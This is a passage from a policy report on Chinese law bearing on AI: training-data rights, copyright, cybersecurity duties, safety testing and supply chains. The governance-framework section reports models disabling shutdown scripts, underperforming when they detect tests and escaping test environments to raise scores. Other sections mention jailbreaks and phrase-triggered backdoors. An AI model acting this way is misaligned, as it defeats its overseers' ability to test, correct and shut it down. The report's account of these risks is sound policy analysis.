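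- If a company discovered a legal problem with its data after training, it could keep its rights in the model, provided that it accepted its legal responsibility and broke no law.

The rule on silent contracts could surprise sellers, especially those who signed before thinking about AI. The rule on finished models would protect a developer's investment, but it would also weaken the incentive to check data before training, because a developer that expects to keep the model might treat compensation as an ordinary business expense.

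Registration is the main way to put these rights into practice. Local governments have set up registration schemes, including a Shanghai pilot for data products, but the legal value of a certificate is still unsettled. The draft would explore treating a certificate as important evidence that a buyer had taken reasonable care, which could reduce or remove the buyer's liability. That would help an AI company that buys data from a registered seller more than it would help a person whose data the seller had taken unlawfully.

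In March 2026 the CCID research institute found that China still had no uniform standard for dividing rights among the collectors, organisers and original holders of data. It considered the problem worst for datasets with no originality, which copyright does not protect. In a dispute involving the data company Datatang, the court struggled to decide who had rights in such a dataset because there was no clear legal basis for them.

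Registration alone cannot fill that gap. Under the Civil Code, only a law can create property rights that bind everyone, so a policy document can encourage companies to respect the three rights in their contracts but cannot impose them on someone who scrapes the data without a contract. At present, a platform would have to sue the scraper for unfair competition. Ye and colleagues say the platform has a good chance of winning if the scraper took data on a large scale and used it to replace the platform's service.

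Holding data property rights does not necessarily entitle a company to train on copyrighted works. The draft permits training only if it does not infringe other people's lawful rights, expressly including copyright. A company could hold a certificate for a collection of novels and still need the novelists' permission to train on it.

### Trade secrets

Companies can also protect data and algorithms by keeping them secret. The State Administration for Market Regulation's new provisions on trade secrets took effect on 1 June 2026 and replaced rules from 1995. They expressly cover data, algorithms, computer programs and code, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026). To qualify, information must have commercial value and not be publicly known, and the company must have taken steps to protect it, such as confidentiality agreements,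 staff training, encryption and limits on access and copying.

A developer could use the trade secret provisions against an employee who copied an unpublished algorithm to a private account, or against a rival who broke into its cloud storage. The provisions also apply to conduct abroad that harms Chinese companies or disrupts competition in China. But a secret loses its protection once it is public, so a laboratory that releases its model for public download cannot later claim the released files as trade secrets. Public web pages are not secret either, although a developer's selection and labelling of them might be.

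Secrecy also makes copyright harder to enforce. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book needs to see the training data, but the company can reply that the data is a trade secret. A law could let a court inspect the data in confidence.

### Exception, licence or payment

The State Council approved its intellectual property plan for 2026 to 2030 on 20 July 2026, National Business Daily reported. According to Labour Daily, it is the first national plan of its kind to call for better rules to protect algorithms and AI-generated content. The plan also proposes exploring rules for "data intellectual property", a term that combines the two possible meanings of 产权. China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) adds that the plan would extend protection to the start of research, with early ownership rules for algorithms and datasets.

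Xinhua's *China to bolster IP protection in emerging fields including AI* (2026) covers the plan's provisions on algorithms, AI output and copyright services, but does not mention whether developers may train on protected works. The answer may instead come from the Copyright Law's implementing regulations, which the State Council has listed for amendment among its preparatory projects for 2026. Because these are administrative regulations, the State Council could use them to add training to the list of copyright exceptions.

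Developers would prefer a free exception. They argue that they cannot negotiate with the author of every work. Negotiating for ten million works, at one hour each, would take about 5,000 working years. Many authors would be impossible to find, and a single work usually makes little difference to a large model. Developers can also point to competitors abroad, since the European Union allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out.

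Authors reply that the difficulty of asking permission does not entitle a company to take their work, particularly when the model may compete with them. An illustrator could lose commissions to an image generator trained on her drawings. Some publishers already print a warning in their books that forbids AI training, but it would have no effect under a copyright exception that allowed free use for training.

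An exception with an opt-out would give those warnings legal force. Developers could use most works without negotiating, and authors could exclude theirs. Developers are already supposed to respect clear refusals under the national standard for training data, so the change would be modest for companies that follow it. But an author cannot withdraw a book from a model already trained on it, and a pirated copy online does not include the warning printed in the book.

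A licensing duty could favour the biggest rights holders and AI developers. iQIYI, for example, could agree on a price with an AI company for thousands of programmes in one contract, while individual authors would need an organisation to negotiate for them. Small developers might find the price too high.

A fourth choice is to let developers use works without permission but make them pay. The Copyright Law already does this for textbooks, whose compilers may include short passages of published works if they pay their authors. With AI, the money would be spread across many more works. If developers paid 100 million yuan a year into a fund that covered 50 million works, each work would earn an average of two yuan a year. The fund could pay more for heavily used works, but only if developers disclosed what they had used.

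The draft data opinions also encourage AI companies to offer money, other data or access to models in exchange for high-quality data. For creators, they suggest benefits such as free, high-quality AI tools. Serving another user costs the companies little, but free tools are a poor substitute for payment to an illustrator who has lost work to them.

Ma Yide, dean of the intellectual property school at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, told National Business Daily that stronger protection helps innovation up to a point, then hinders it. He would set the level of protection by industry. For AI training, that could mean a broad exception for ordinary web text and licences for films, music and recent books, whose rights holders are easier to identify and have more to lose. This would be harder to administer than a single rule, but most payments would be for works where a licensing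 market can function.

The State Council could create a free exception through the implementing regulations. It could not require payment that way, because the Copyright Law's list covers only uses that require no payment. To make payment compulsory, the legislature would have to amend the Copyright Law or include a payment scheme in the general AI law. Authors who want payment therefore have more reason than developers to press for a new law.

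## Cybersecurity and the safety of AI models

Cybersecurity (网络安全) is fifth on the State Council's list of common elements. The Chinese word 安全 can mean "security" or "safety", so official texts on "AI 安全" may concern the protection of networks against attack or the safety of the AI system itself. The Cybersecurity Law has governed network protection since 2017. An unsafe AI system might, for example, help criminals or act against its operators' instructions.

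China has detailed, binding law on cybersecurity, which covers problems such as a thief copying a model from a company's servers. On the safety of the models themselves, it has mostly guidance, apart from the rules on what chatbots may say. A model that explains to any customer how to break into other people's servers is unsafe, however well the company protects its own network.

### Duties of a company that hosts a model

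CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a full English translation of the law, defines a "network operator" as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with three million users on its own servers and sells a bank access to the model. Both the company and the bank are network operators under this definition.

Every operator must protect its network under a graded system (等级保护) with five ranks. The rank depends on the harm that a successful attack would cause:

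| Rank | Harm from a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals or organisations, but no threat to society at large |
| 2 | Severe harm to individuals or organisations, or a threat to social order and the public interest |
| 3 | A severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a threat to national security |
| 4 | An exceptionally severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a severe threat to national security |
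| 5 | An exceptionally severe threat to national security |

The chatbot would probably be at rank 2 or 3. A leak of three million people's conversations could severely harm many of them, and an attacker who took control of the chatbot could use it to spread false news.

The ranks are harder to apply to a model that the company has not released. If attackers shut down its test server, nobody outside the company would notice, which suggests rank 1. If they stole a model that was good at cyberattacks, they might threaten national security, which suggests rank 3 or higher. The State Council's planned regulation on graded protection could settle which of these harms determines the rank.

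At any rank, the company must put someone in charge of cybersecurity, write internal security procedures and defend against viruses and intrusions. It must back up important data, use measures such as encryption, and keep network logs for at least six months. If the company discovers a flaw in its product, it must fix the flaw immediately, tell users and report it to regulators.

That duty clearly covers a bug that lets one user read another's chats. It may or may not cover a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The law's wording, "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks", is broad enough to include jailbreaks, but people find new ones all the time and a company could hardly report each one.

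Operators of critical infrastructure have further duties. The law lists fields such as energy, transport, finance and public information services, and covers systems whose failure could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. These operators, which may well include large banks, must check the backgrounds of key staff, keep disaster backups, rehearse their emergency plans, and test their networks at least once a year, sending the results to the responsible department.

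Supplying the bank would not by itself make the company critical infrastructure, but some of the bank's duties would affect the company through their contract. The bank must sign security and confidentiality agreements with its suppliers, and it would probably want its yearly test to cover the connection to the model. Some purchases also need a national security review, which is a supply-chain matter.

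Operators must also report serious incidents under CAC measures in force since 1 November 2025. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* explains that the measures take their four levels of severity from a recommended national standard. Operators must report incidents from the second-lowest level up, which includes leaks of more than one million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

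Critical infrastructure operators have one hour to report an incident to the police and the department responsible for their protection. Other operators have four hours to report to the provincial office of the CAC, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* adds that both must send a second report once they have resolved the incident.

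Suppose the company discovers at 9 a.m. that attackers have stolen the chat records of 1.2 million people, including many of the bank's customers. The company must report the theft by 1 p.m. If the bank also has to report it, the bank has only an hour from when it finds out, which may not be until the company tells it. A careful bank would put a much shorter deadline in the contract for the company to notify it.

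These rules don't cover a model that works as designed but gives dangerous help, because China's Cybersecurity Law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and reliable and protecting the data on them. If a chatbot explained how to make a poison, no network or data would be harmed, so the company would probably have nothing to report.

The law is more relevant to model safety where it forbids providing programs "specifically used" for intrusion or data theft. Someone who adapted a model for hacking and sold it to criminals would probably break that rule. The developer of a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking probably would not break it, because the model is not specifically for intrusion.

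### Article 20 and the higher fines

The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. The state will also improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, and promote the use and healthy development of AI. The article's second paragraph supports using AI to protect networks. Article 20 therefore already brings three of the State Council's common elements (data, computing power and algorithms) into the law on a fourth, cybersecurity.

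The first draft, submitted in September 2025, did not mention AI, and the legislature added the article in the second draft after suggestions from lawmakers and the public, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

Article 20 is "first-ever" in the sense that it is the first article in the three general statutes specifically about AI. The Personal Information Protection Law had already mentioned AI in 2021, when it required the CAC to write special rules for the technology. Before Article 20, nearly all the rules written for AI were departmental rules.

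Caixin Global saw the amendment as part of a shift away from a single AI law, which had stalled. That interpretation was reasonable at the time, but it seems less likely to be right since the State Council's plan of May 2026.

Article 20 commits only the state to act. It places no obligations on companies, so a developer that never tested its model would not violate it. The law has no penalty for breaching the article.

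Legally, it serves mainly as a basis for other rules. Legal 500 notes that it sets no detailed compliance duties but raises AI governance to the level of a statute. Zhang Yanlai, who heads a law firm in Zhejiang, told Caixin that it provides a foundation for later AI safety regulations.

Article 20 is a rather weak basis because it does not specify who should assess AI risks, which systems they should assess or what happens if a system fails. Article 25 of the same law, on important network equipment and specialised security products, is much more specific. Regulators publish a catalogue of these products, and nobody may sell or supply them until they have passed a security test or been certified by a qualified body.

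The amendment had a more immediate effect on fines. The old maximum for failing to protect a network was 100,000 yuan for ordinary operators and 1 million for critical infrastructure operators, according to the Library of Congress. The new scale depends more on the consequences:

| Situation | Ordinary operator (yuan) | Critical infrastructure operator (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to carry out duties | 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–100,000 |
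| Refusal to correct the failure, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 100,000–1 million |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2 million | 500,000–2 million |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2–10 million | 2–10 million |

The Library of Congress gives 2 million yuan as the new maximum fine for ordinary operators. But the paragraph with the highest fines also refers to them, so an ordinary operator could in principle be fined 10 million yuan if its failure brought down a bank or a power grid. The individuals responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. For a leak of chat records, the company could still be fined much more under the Personal Information Protection Law.

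The amended law also applies to any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. Previously, the only conduct abroad it covered was attacks on critical infrastructure. If the consequences are severe, the authorities can freeze the assets of those responsible. They might hold a foreign company responsible for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that broke into a Chinese network.

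### The call for testing and certification

At its executive meeting of 29 June 2026, the State Council called for better "systems and rules" on AI testing and certification, and for a "dynamically adaptive" safety supervision system that sorts AI by type and level of risk, according to Xinhua's Chinese account. Xinhua's English account omits these plans and has only a phrase about upholding "the bottom line of AI security", which readers might take to mean cybersecurity rather than the safety of AI itself.

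Two days later, Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, concluded in its briefing *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases", meaning that developers might need clearance before releasing a model.

This is plausible because products normally go through testing and certification before sale, and Article 25 already works this way for network equipment. Public chatbots also need something close to clearance, because the CAC tests them before it grants the service filing. A wider system could cover models that the filing does not, such as those that companies sell only to other businesses. It could also test for more than unlawful or unreliable content, including skill at cyberattacks.

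But the State Council did not mention release, and certification can be voluntary. Another article of the Cybersecurity Law only "encourages" companies to offer certification and testing services. Later official texts did not repeat the call. On 9 October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on new productive forces that called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. A week later, another State Council meeting asked for measures graded by industry and stronger risk assessment. National Business Daily's account mentions neither testing nor certification.

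In the same article, Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, proposed varying the approval requirements by sector. AI tools for medicine, finance, energy and government services would need safety tests before launch, along with filing and review, and a person would always make the final decision in high-risk cases. Companies could test office and entertainment tools themselves. Pan's proposal would regulate how models are used in risky settings, while the check that Trivium expects would apply to a model's release.

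In November the NDRC also promised safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle, which for a developer would run from design and training to launch, daily operation and withdrawal. The service filing is mostly a check on a chatbot shortly before launch, so standards could be most useful at the other stages. For example, a model may become less safe after launch if its developer connects it to email or payment systems.

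Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported that the industry ministry counted nearly 200 important AI standards in August 2026. The number of standards matters less than whether the new standards are mandatory, which the NDRC did not specify. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, so a mandatory safety standard could bind a hosted chatbot without a new AI law. However, the Cybersecurity Law's fines for faulty products cover malicious programs, unfixed flaws and early withdrawal of security support, and do not mention breaches of a standard.

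### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official account of AI safety is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published it on 14 September 2026, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is the current version, but some legal guides still describe version 2.0, from September 2025.

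The framework is non-binding guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they deal with companies, according to Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that ignored it would not be breaking the law by doing so, but might find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

Wen also described how the three versions differ. The first, in 2024, dealt mainly with faults in AI systems and harms from their use. The second added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that this version also introduced principles for grading risks. Version 3.0 separately covers AI agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, because their mistakes can do physical damage.

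The framework sorts risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, including false answers, poisoned training data and theft of a model's parameters.
- Application risks come from use or misuse, such as an agent with too many permissions or a robot that injures someone.
- Derivative risks affect society more widely, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

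Version 3.0 discusses loss of control, citing industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task and models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also cites cases in which models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that people may not be able to predict or control how fast it develops.

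The safety of AI models overlaps with network security when AI is used in cyberattacks or carries them out itself. TC260 warns that attackers can now launch complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail against AI that changes its methods. An AI agent with a legitimate task may also attack a system that prevents it from completing the task. The Cybersecurity Law would apply once the agent broke into a network, but it does not require anyone to check beforehand whether an agent is likely to do so.

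Officials acknowledge that testing has not kept up. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needs routine professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an approach that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, with tests that change as the technology does.

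### What a new law could add

A general AI law could turn the risk assessment promised in Article 20 into duties for companies. The simplest way would be to copy Article 25. Regulators would list the kinds of model that need testing, approve the testing bodies, and forbid the release of those models until they pass.

Copying the fines as well would work badly. Someone who sells untested equipment loses the illegal gains and is fined up to five times that amount, but if there are no gains, the highest fine is 100,000 yuan. A developer that released a dangerous model as a free download might have no gains.

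The case for clearance is strongest for models that anyone can download. As TC260 points out, users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy. A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake within hours, so regulators can more easily accept tests after launch.

The framework's own examples are also a reason not to rely on a single test. A model that behaves well only because it has detected the test could get a certificate and then act differently in use. Testing would also delay releases, most of all for developers that update their models every few weeks. A law could limit both problems by requiring full tests only for the riskiest models and repeating some of those tests after release.

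Lawmakers would then have to decide how to define the riskiest models. At its October meeting, the State Council graded AI by industry. The framework grades a system by the setting in which people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. For example, a very capable general model sold as an office assistant would be low-risk under Pan's scheme, and its developer could test it without outside checks. Under the framework, its intelligence and large number of users could put it in a high tier.

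A law could also require companies to report AI incidents, as they already report cyberattacks. A developer whose model had resisted shutdown or helped to plan an attack would have to tell the authorities within hours, even if no network had failed. These reports would alert officials to incidents that call for the emergency response system in the October opinion.

Of these additions, risk tiers have the strongest support in official texts, because the State Council called for them in both June and October. Support for testing and certification comes mainly from the June meeting, and support for compulsory clearance of models in general comes mainly from analysts' interpretation of that meeting. Xinhua (2025) reported that in October 2025 Hao Ping, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, called for a legislative framework to ensure that AI meets security standards, with continuous monitoring.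 He was speaking as an individual member, and the committee has not adopted the idea.

None of these texts places tests or tiers in the general AI law. Even the NDRC's November statement, as Caixin reported it, kept the life-cycle standards separate from that law. The government could therefore introduce tiers and tests through standards and CAC rules before the general law exists. Those rules could cite Article 20, but that article is about what the state will support and strengthen, so a company barred from releasing its model could reasonably argue that the article does not authorise the ban.

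## Supply-chain security

Supply-chain security (供应链安全) is the last common element on the State Council's list. In April 2026 the State Council issued two sets of administrative regulations on the subject, one on industrial and supply chains and the other on foreign laws that apply outside their own countries. Both could matter to a Chinese AI company that loses access to foreign chips or software, though neither was written specifically for AI.

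### What an AI company depends on

A company that runs a chatbot needs AI chips, and the factories that make them need lithography machines, design software and other tools from a few mostly foreign firms. The chips and machines contain minerals such as gallium, germanium and rare earths, which China largely refines itself. Developers also rely on software frameworks such as PyTorch, which Meta created, and on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Many adapt an open-source model instead of training their own, and rent servers from a cloud provider.

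One risk is losing access to a supplier. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced Nvidia chips and the equipment to make them. Another risk is that a component has a hidden flaw. For example, a model with a backdoor might behave normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase.

Protection against one of these risks may do nothing about the other. A stockpile of chips helps during an embargo, but not if the chips themselves are faulty. An open-source model is hard to withdraw once a company has downloaded it, but someone may have tampered with it beforehand. Officials have had both worries about Nvidia. In July 2025 the CAC summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. The government was also trying to reduce dependence on American chips at the time.

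### The State Council's regulations

The State Council's plan of May 2026 includes regulations on industrial and supply chains that were already in force. Premier Li Qiang signed them on 31 March as Order No. 834, and they took effect when they were published on 7 April. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026) includes an English translation and an official explanation. The Ministry of Justice, which led the drafting, said that China had rules on emergency supplies, export control and countermeasures, but no legislation dedicated to supply-chain security.

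Most of the 18 articles are instructions to government bodies, which must list critical sectors, monitor supplies in those sectors, build up reserves and prepare for emergencies. If a disruption threatens national security or economic and social stability, the State Council can order emergency production or use of reserves, and companies must cooperate. Companies and research institutions must also keep their core technologies, information systems and data "safe and controllable", a phrase the regulations do not define.

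The regulations do not mention AI by name. Their closest reference is a commitment to make supply chains more digital and "intelligent". AI chips could still be on the list of critical sectors, which the government had not published as of late April, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). If they are, officials might be able to direct scarce chips to particular users in an emergency.

The regulations also allow investigations of foreign governments and companies. The Ministry of Commerce set out the procedure in June 2026, and Akin Gump's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) summarises the measures. The ministry can open a case itself or act on evidence from an affected company. It can send questionnaires, hold hearings and inspect sites, including those abroad. Those under investigation may defend themselves, but if they refuse to cooperate, the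 ministry can decide on the evidence it has.

To assess the harm, the ministry looks at the effect on supplies of materials, technology, capital, data and staff, on flows of goods, money and information, and on the competitiveness of Chinese industry. The possible measures depend on the target:

| Target | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Foreign governments and international organisations | Trade restrictions, special fees, and sanctions on people and organisations involved in their actions |
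| Foreign companies and individuals | Restrictions on trade, investment in China, dealings with Chinese partners, and staff living or working in China |
| Companies and individuals in China that do not carry out the measures | Exclusion from government procurement, and limits on trade and on sending data abroad |

A Chinese AI company could therefore get into trouble for continuing to buy from a banned supplier. How often this will happen is less clear, and Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) called enforcement uncertain soon after the regulations came out.

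### Security review of purchases

China's main check for compromised components is the national security review under the Cybersecurity Law. Operators of critical infrastructure must undergo this review when they buy network products and services that may affect national security. The Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since February 2022, set out the procedure and cover high-performance computers, servers and cloud services.

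Suppose a large bank that counts as critical infrastructure wants to run AI models on a foreign company's cloud:

1. The bank considers what risks to national security the service could create. Its contract must require the supplier to cooperate with a review. The supplier must also promise not to take users' data unlawfully, and not to stop supply or technical support without good reason.
2. If the service may affect national security, the bank applies to the Cybersecurity Review Office, which is part of the CAC. It submits the contract and an analysis of the risks.
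3. The office has ten working days to decide whether a review is necessary.
4. A preliminary review takes up to 30 working days, or 45 in a complex case. The office considers whether anyone could use the service to control or disrupt the bank's systems, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt the supply.
5. Other agencies have 15 working days to comment on the office's proposed conclusion. If they agree with it, the office sends the bank its decision.
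6. If they disagree, a special review follows. This normally takes up to 90 working days, but the office can extend it.

A complex case could take 160 working days, more than seven months, before any extension. A bank that used the service without passing the review would face a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

Regulators can also start a review themselves. In 2023 they reviewed Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. Xie Shipo, Jiang Ruixin and colleagues (2026) of Han Kun report in *商务部集中发布四项反制措施* that the office began a review of products from Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company, on 6 August 2026. The day before, the Ministry of Commerce had opened China's first national security investigation under the Foreign Trade Law, into imported office printers and copiers with foreign system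 software.

The ministry announced the printer investigation together with several countermeasures, so trade disputes may have influenced the timing. The ministry might use the same power to investigate foreign AI servers. But an AI developer that does not operate critical infrastructure does not have to apply for a review of what it buys or downloads. It could build a popular chatbot on an open-source model that no official has examined for backdoors.

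### Controls on minerals and technology exports

China also restricts what companies may send abroad. Under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, exporters need a licence for military goods, for goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and for other items that affect national security. The Ministry of Commerce can restrict exports to particular foreign organisations. It added ten American organisations to its control list in June 2026, according to a Shenzhen government digest, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

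The mineral controls matter most to chipmakers. In October 2025 China announced a large expansion, which included case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. It suspended the expansion a month later as part of a deal with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) and Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) give the dates for the main controls:

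| Control | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 controls on five rare earths and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| April 2025 licences for seven other rare earths | In force |
| Curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and some other materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

These controls give the government bargaining power because foreign manufacturers need the minerals, but they do not directly secure any chips for Chinese AI companies. Using that power encourages foreign buyers to find other sources, which would weaken it over time.

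China has separate regulations for technology exports and a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the American government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added technologies for personalised recommendations and for AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, to the catalogue. To sell a restricted technology abroad, a company must get initial approval from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations, and then a licence for the contract.

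China IP Law Update's translation of the 2026 plan lists a revision of the technology import and export regulations among the projects in preparation. The State Council could tighten control over the transfer of AI models through that revision or by updating the catalogue, without a general AI law.

### Limits on foreign AI chips

The government has restricted purchases of foreign AI chips less openly, and the restrictions are known mainly from press reports based on unnamed sources. The ministries concerned have not answered Reuters' questions. Most of the reports are about Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still very useful for training models. The United States agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

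In January 2026 the authorities told customs agents that Nvidia's H200 chips were not permitted, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. By July officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. Companies had to state in their applications how many chips they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries under case-by-case import licences came in August, but most of the chips each company had American permission to buy still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

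By early November about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

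Each of the chips in Hong Kong can do roughly one quadrillion calculations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so together they would provide about 600 EFLOPS. That is more than a quarter of China's official total computing capacity for June 2026, if the total uses the same precision.

The government has reason to accept this drawback because the United States has blocked the H200 before and could do so again, and because Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve. Officials reportedly want companies to run models on Chinese chips and keep the H200 for training, where Chinese alternatives are weaker.

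But the restrictions may make the other supply-chain risk worse. Some companies have bought through intermediaries, and by late October a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers in that market can be less sure where a server has been or who has altered it. Companies also have little basis for challenging a refusal if the government does not publish its criteria.

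### When a foreign supplier stops deliveries

Order No. 834 applies to foreign companies that break normal market principles by interrupting transactions, if this causes or threatens substantial harm to China's supply-chain security. For example, if the US government made an American chip company stop supplying a Chinese AI developer, the developer could ask China's Ministry of Commerce to investigate. The law firm Akin Gump warns that a company could trigger an investigation just by obeying the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

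A small developer might struggle to show that its loss threatened the security of China's supply chains. It could have a better chance under the Ministry of Commerce's older *不可靠实体清单规定* (2020), the provisions on the Unreliable Entity List. These also cover interrupted transactions, but serious damage to one Chinese company's lawful rights is enough for a listing. A listed supplier can be banned from trading with China or investing there.

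The regulations on improper foreign jurisdiction, Order No. 835, are a less natural basis for this case. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) requires the Ministry of Justice to consider whether the foreign measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the country regulating it, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. When an American company ships chips from the United States, the conduct has an obvious connection with that country.

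If a South Korean company stopped supplying memory chips because of an American rule, the connection with the United States would be weaker, so the Ministry of Justice would have more reason to declare the rule improper. Once it did, nobody could lawfully carry out the rule or help to do so. The ministry can grant exceptions to Chinese citizens and organisations, which might include the supplier's Chinese subsidiary but apparently not its Korean parent.

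A foreign company that takes part in carrying out an improper measure could be placed on a "malicious entity list". The authorities could then freeze its assets in China or forbid Chinese companies to do business with it, according to Zheng Ting, Ying Eryin and colleagues (2026) of Han Kun in *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*. The Korean case could also come under the Ministry of Commerce's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021), known as the Blocking Rules. These cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from dealing with third countries, so they would not apply to the American supplier.

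| Rule | American supplier obeying an American order | Korean supplier obeying an American order |
|---|---|---|
| Order No. 834 (2026) | Could apply, if the harm is substantial | Could apply, if the harm is substantial |
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Could apply | Could apply |
| Order No. 835 (2026) | Possible, but a weak case | Stronger case |
| Blocking Rules (2021) | Do not apply | Could apply |

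The developer might also sue for compensation. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) lists claims for damages among the tools in Order No. 835. Zhong Lun describes a recent Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign business partner that had suspended payments because of another country's sanctions. But a court can order payment of a debt much more easily than it can get an American company to export chips in breach of American criminal law.

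Punishing the supplier would not restore the deliveries. A ban on dealings with it would also cut off its other Chinese customers, some of whom may still have been receiving chips. The threat of punishment is most useful against a supplier that earns a lot in China and has competitors who could replace it, and much less useful against the only company that makes a particular chip or machine.

### What an AI law could add

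A general AI law could refer to the existing rules and commit the state to securing supply chains, much as Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits it to supporting algorithms and computing power. The State Council already has a separate regulation on supply chains. The Ministry of Justice described that regulation's approach as a "small incision", meaning a short text that addresses a specific problem and works alongside existing rules. This evidence is indirect, but it makes a brief article with general goals more likely.

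The law could instead require each AI company to keep a list of its main components, such as chips, software frameworks, base models and cloud services. If someone found a backdoor in a popular open-source model, regulators could use these lists to quickly identify the services that used it. Regulators already learn an app's base model when it registers. Officials could also see how many companies depended on the same foreign supplier, which would help them plan reserves. Order No. 834 currently allows companies to report supply-chain threats but does not require them to.

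No official plan has proposed such a list. The closest official support is a call by Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, to routinely test open-source components for backdoors, but such tests would not require every company to report what it uses.

Companies would have good reason to dislike the duty, since a complete list might reveal chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. If the list leaked, the company and its suppliers could face American sanctions. Regulators would have to keep the lists confidential, and even then some companies might leave out the components that officials most need to know about.

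The government might not need an AI law to make companies list components, either. Order No. 834 already requires companies to improve their systems for preventing risks to core technologies. The CAC could cite that requirement in a departmental rule on component lists, although a company could object that a general duty to manage risk does not require it to tell the government about every supplier.

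## Rules for particular uses of AI

The usual list of six areas leaves out the end of the State Council's sentence. In the translation in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the State Council also wants better legislation "to regulate key application scenarios", but does not list those scenarios in the sentence.

The omission matters because the same model can come under different rules depending on its use. Suppose a developer licenses one language model to three customers. The first builds a virtual boyfriend and must remind users how long they have been chatting. The second builds an agent that pays invoices and should have a person confirm risky payments. The third is a bank that uses the model to sort loan applications, and it may soon need approval from its risk committee.

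| Use | Main instrument | Rank | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots and other human-like services | Interim measures of 10 April 2026 | Departmental rules | In force since 15 July |
| AI agents | Guidelines of 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance | Issued, not binding |
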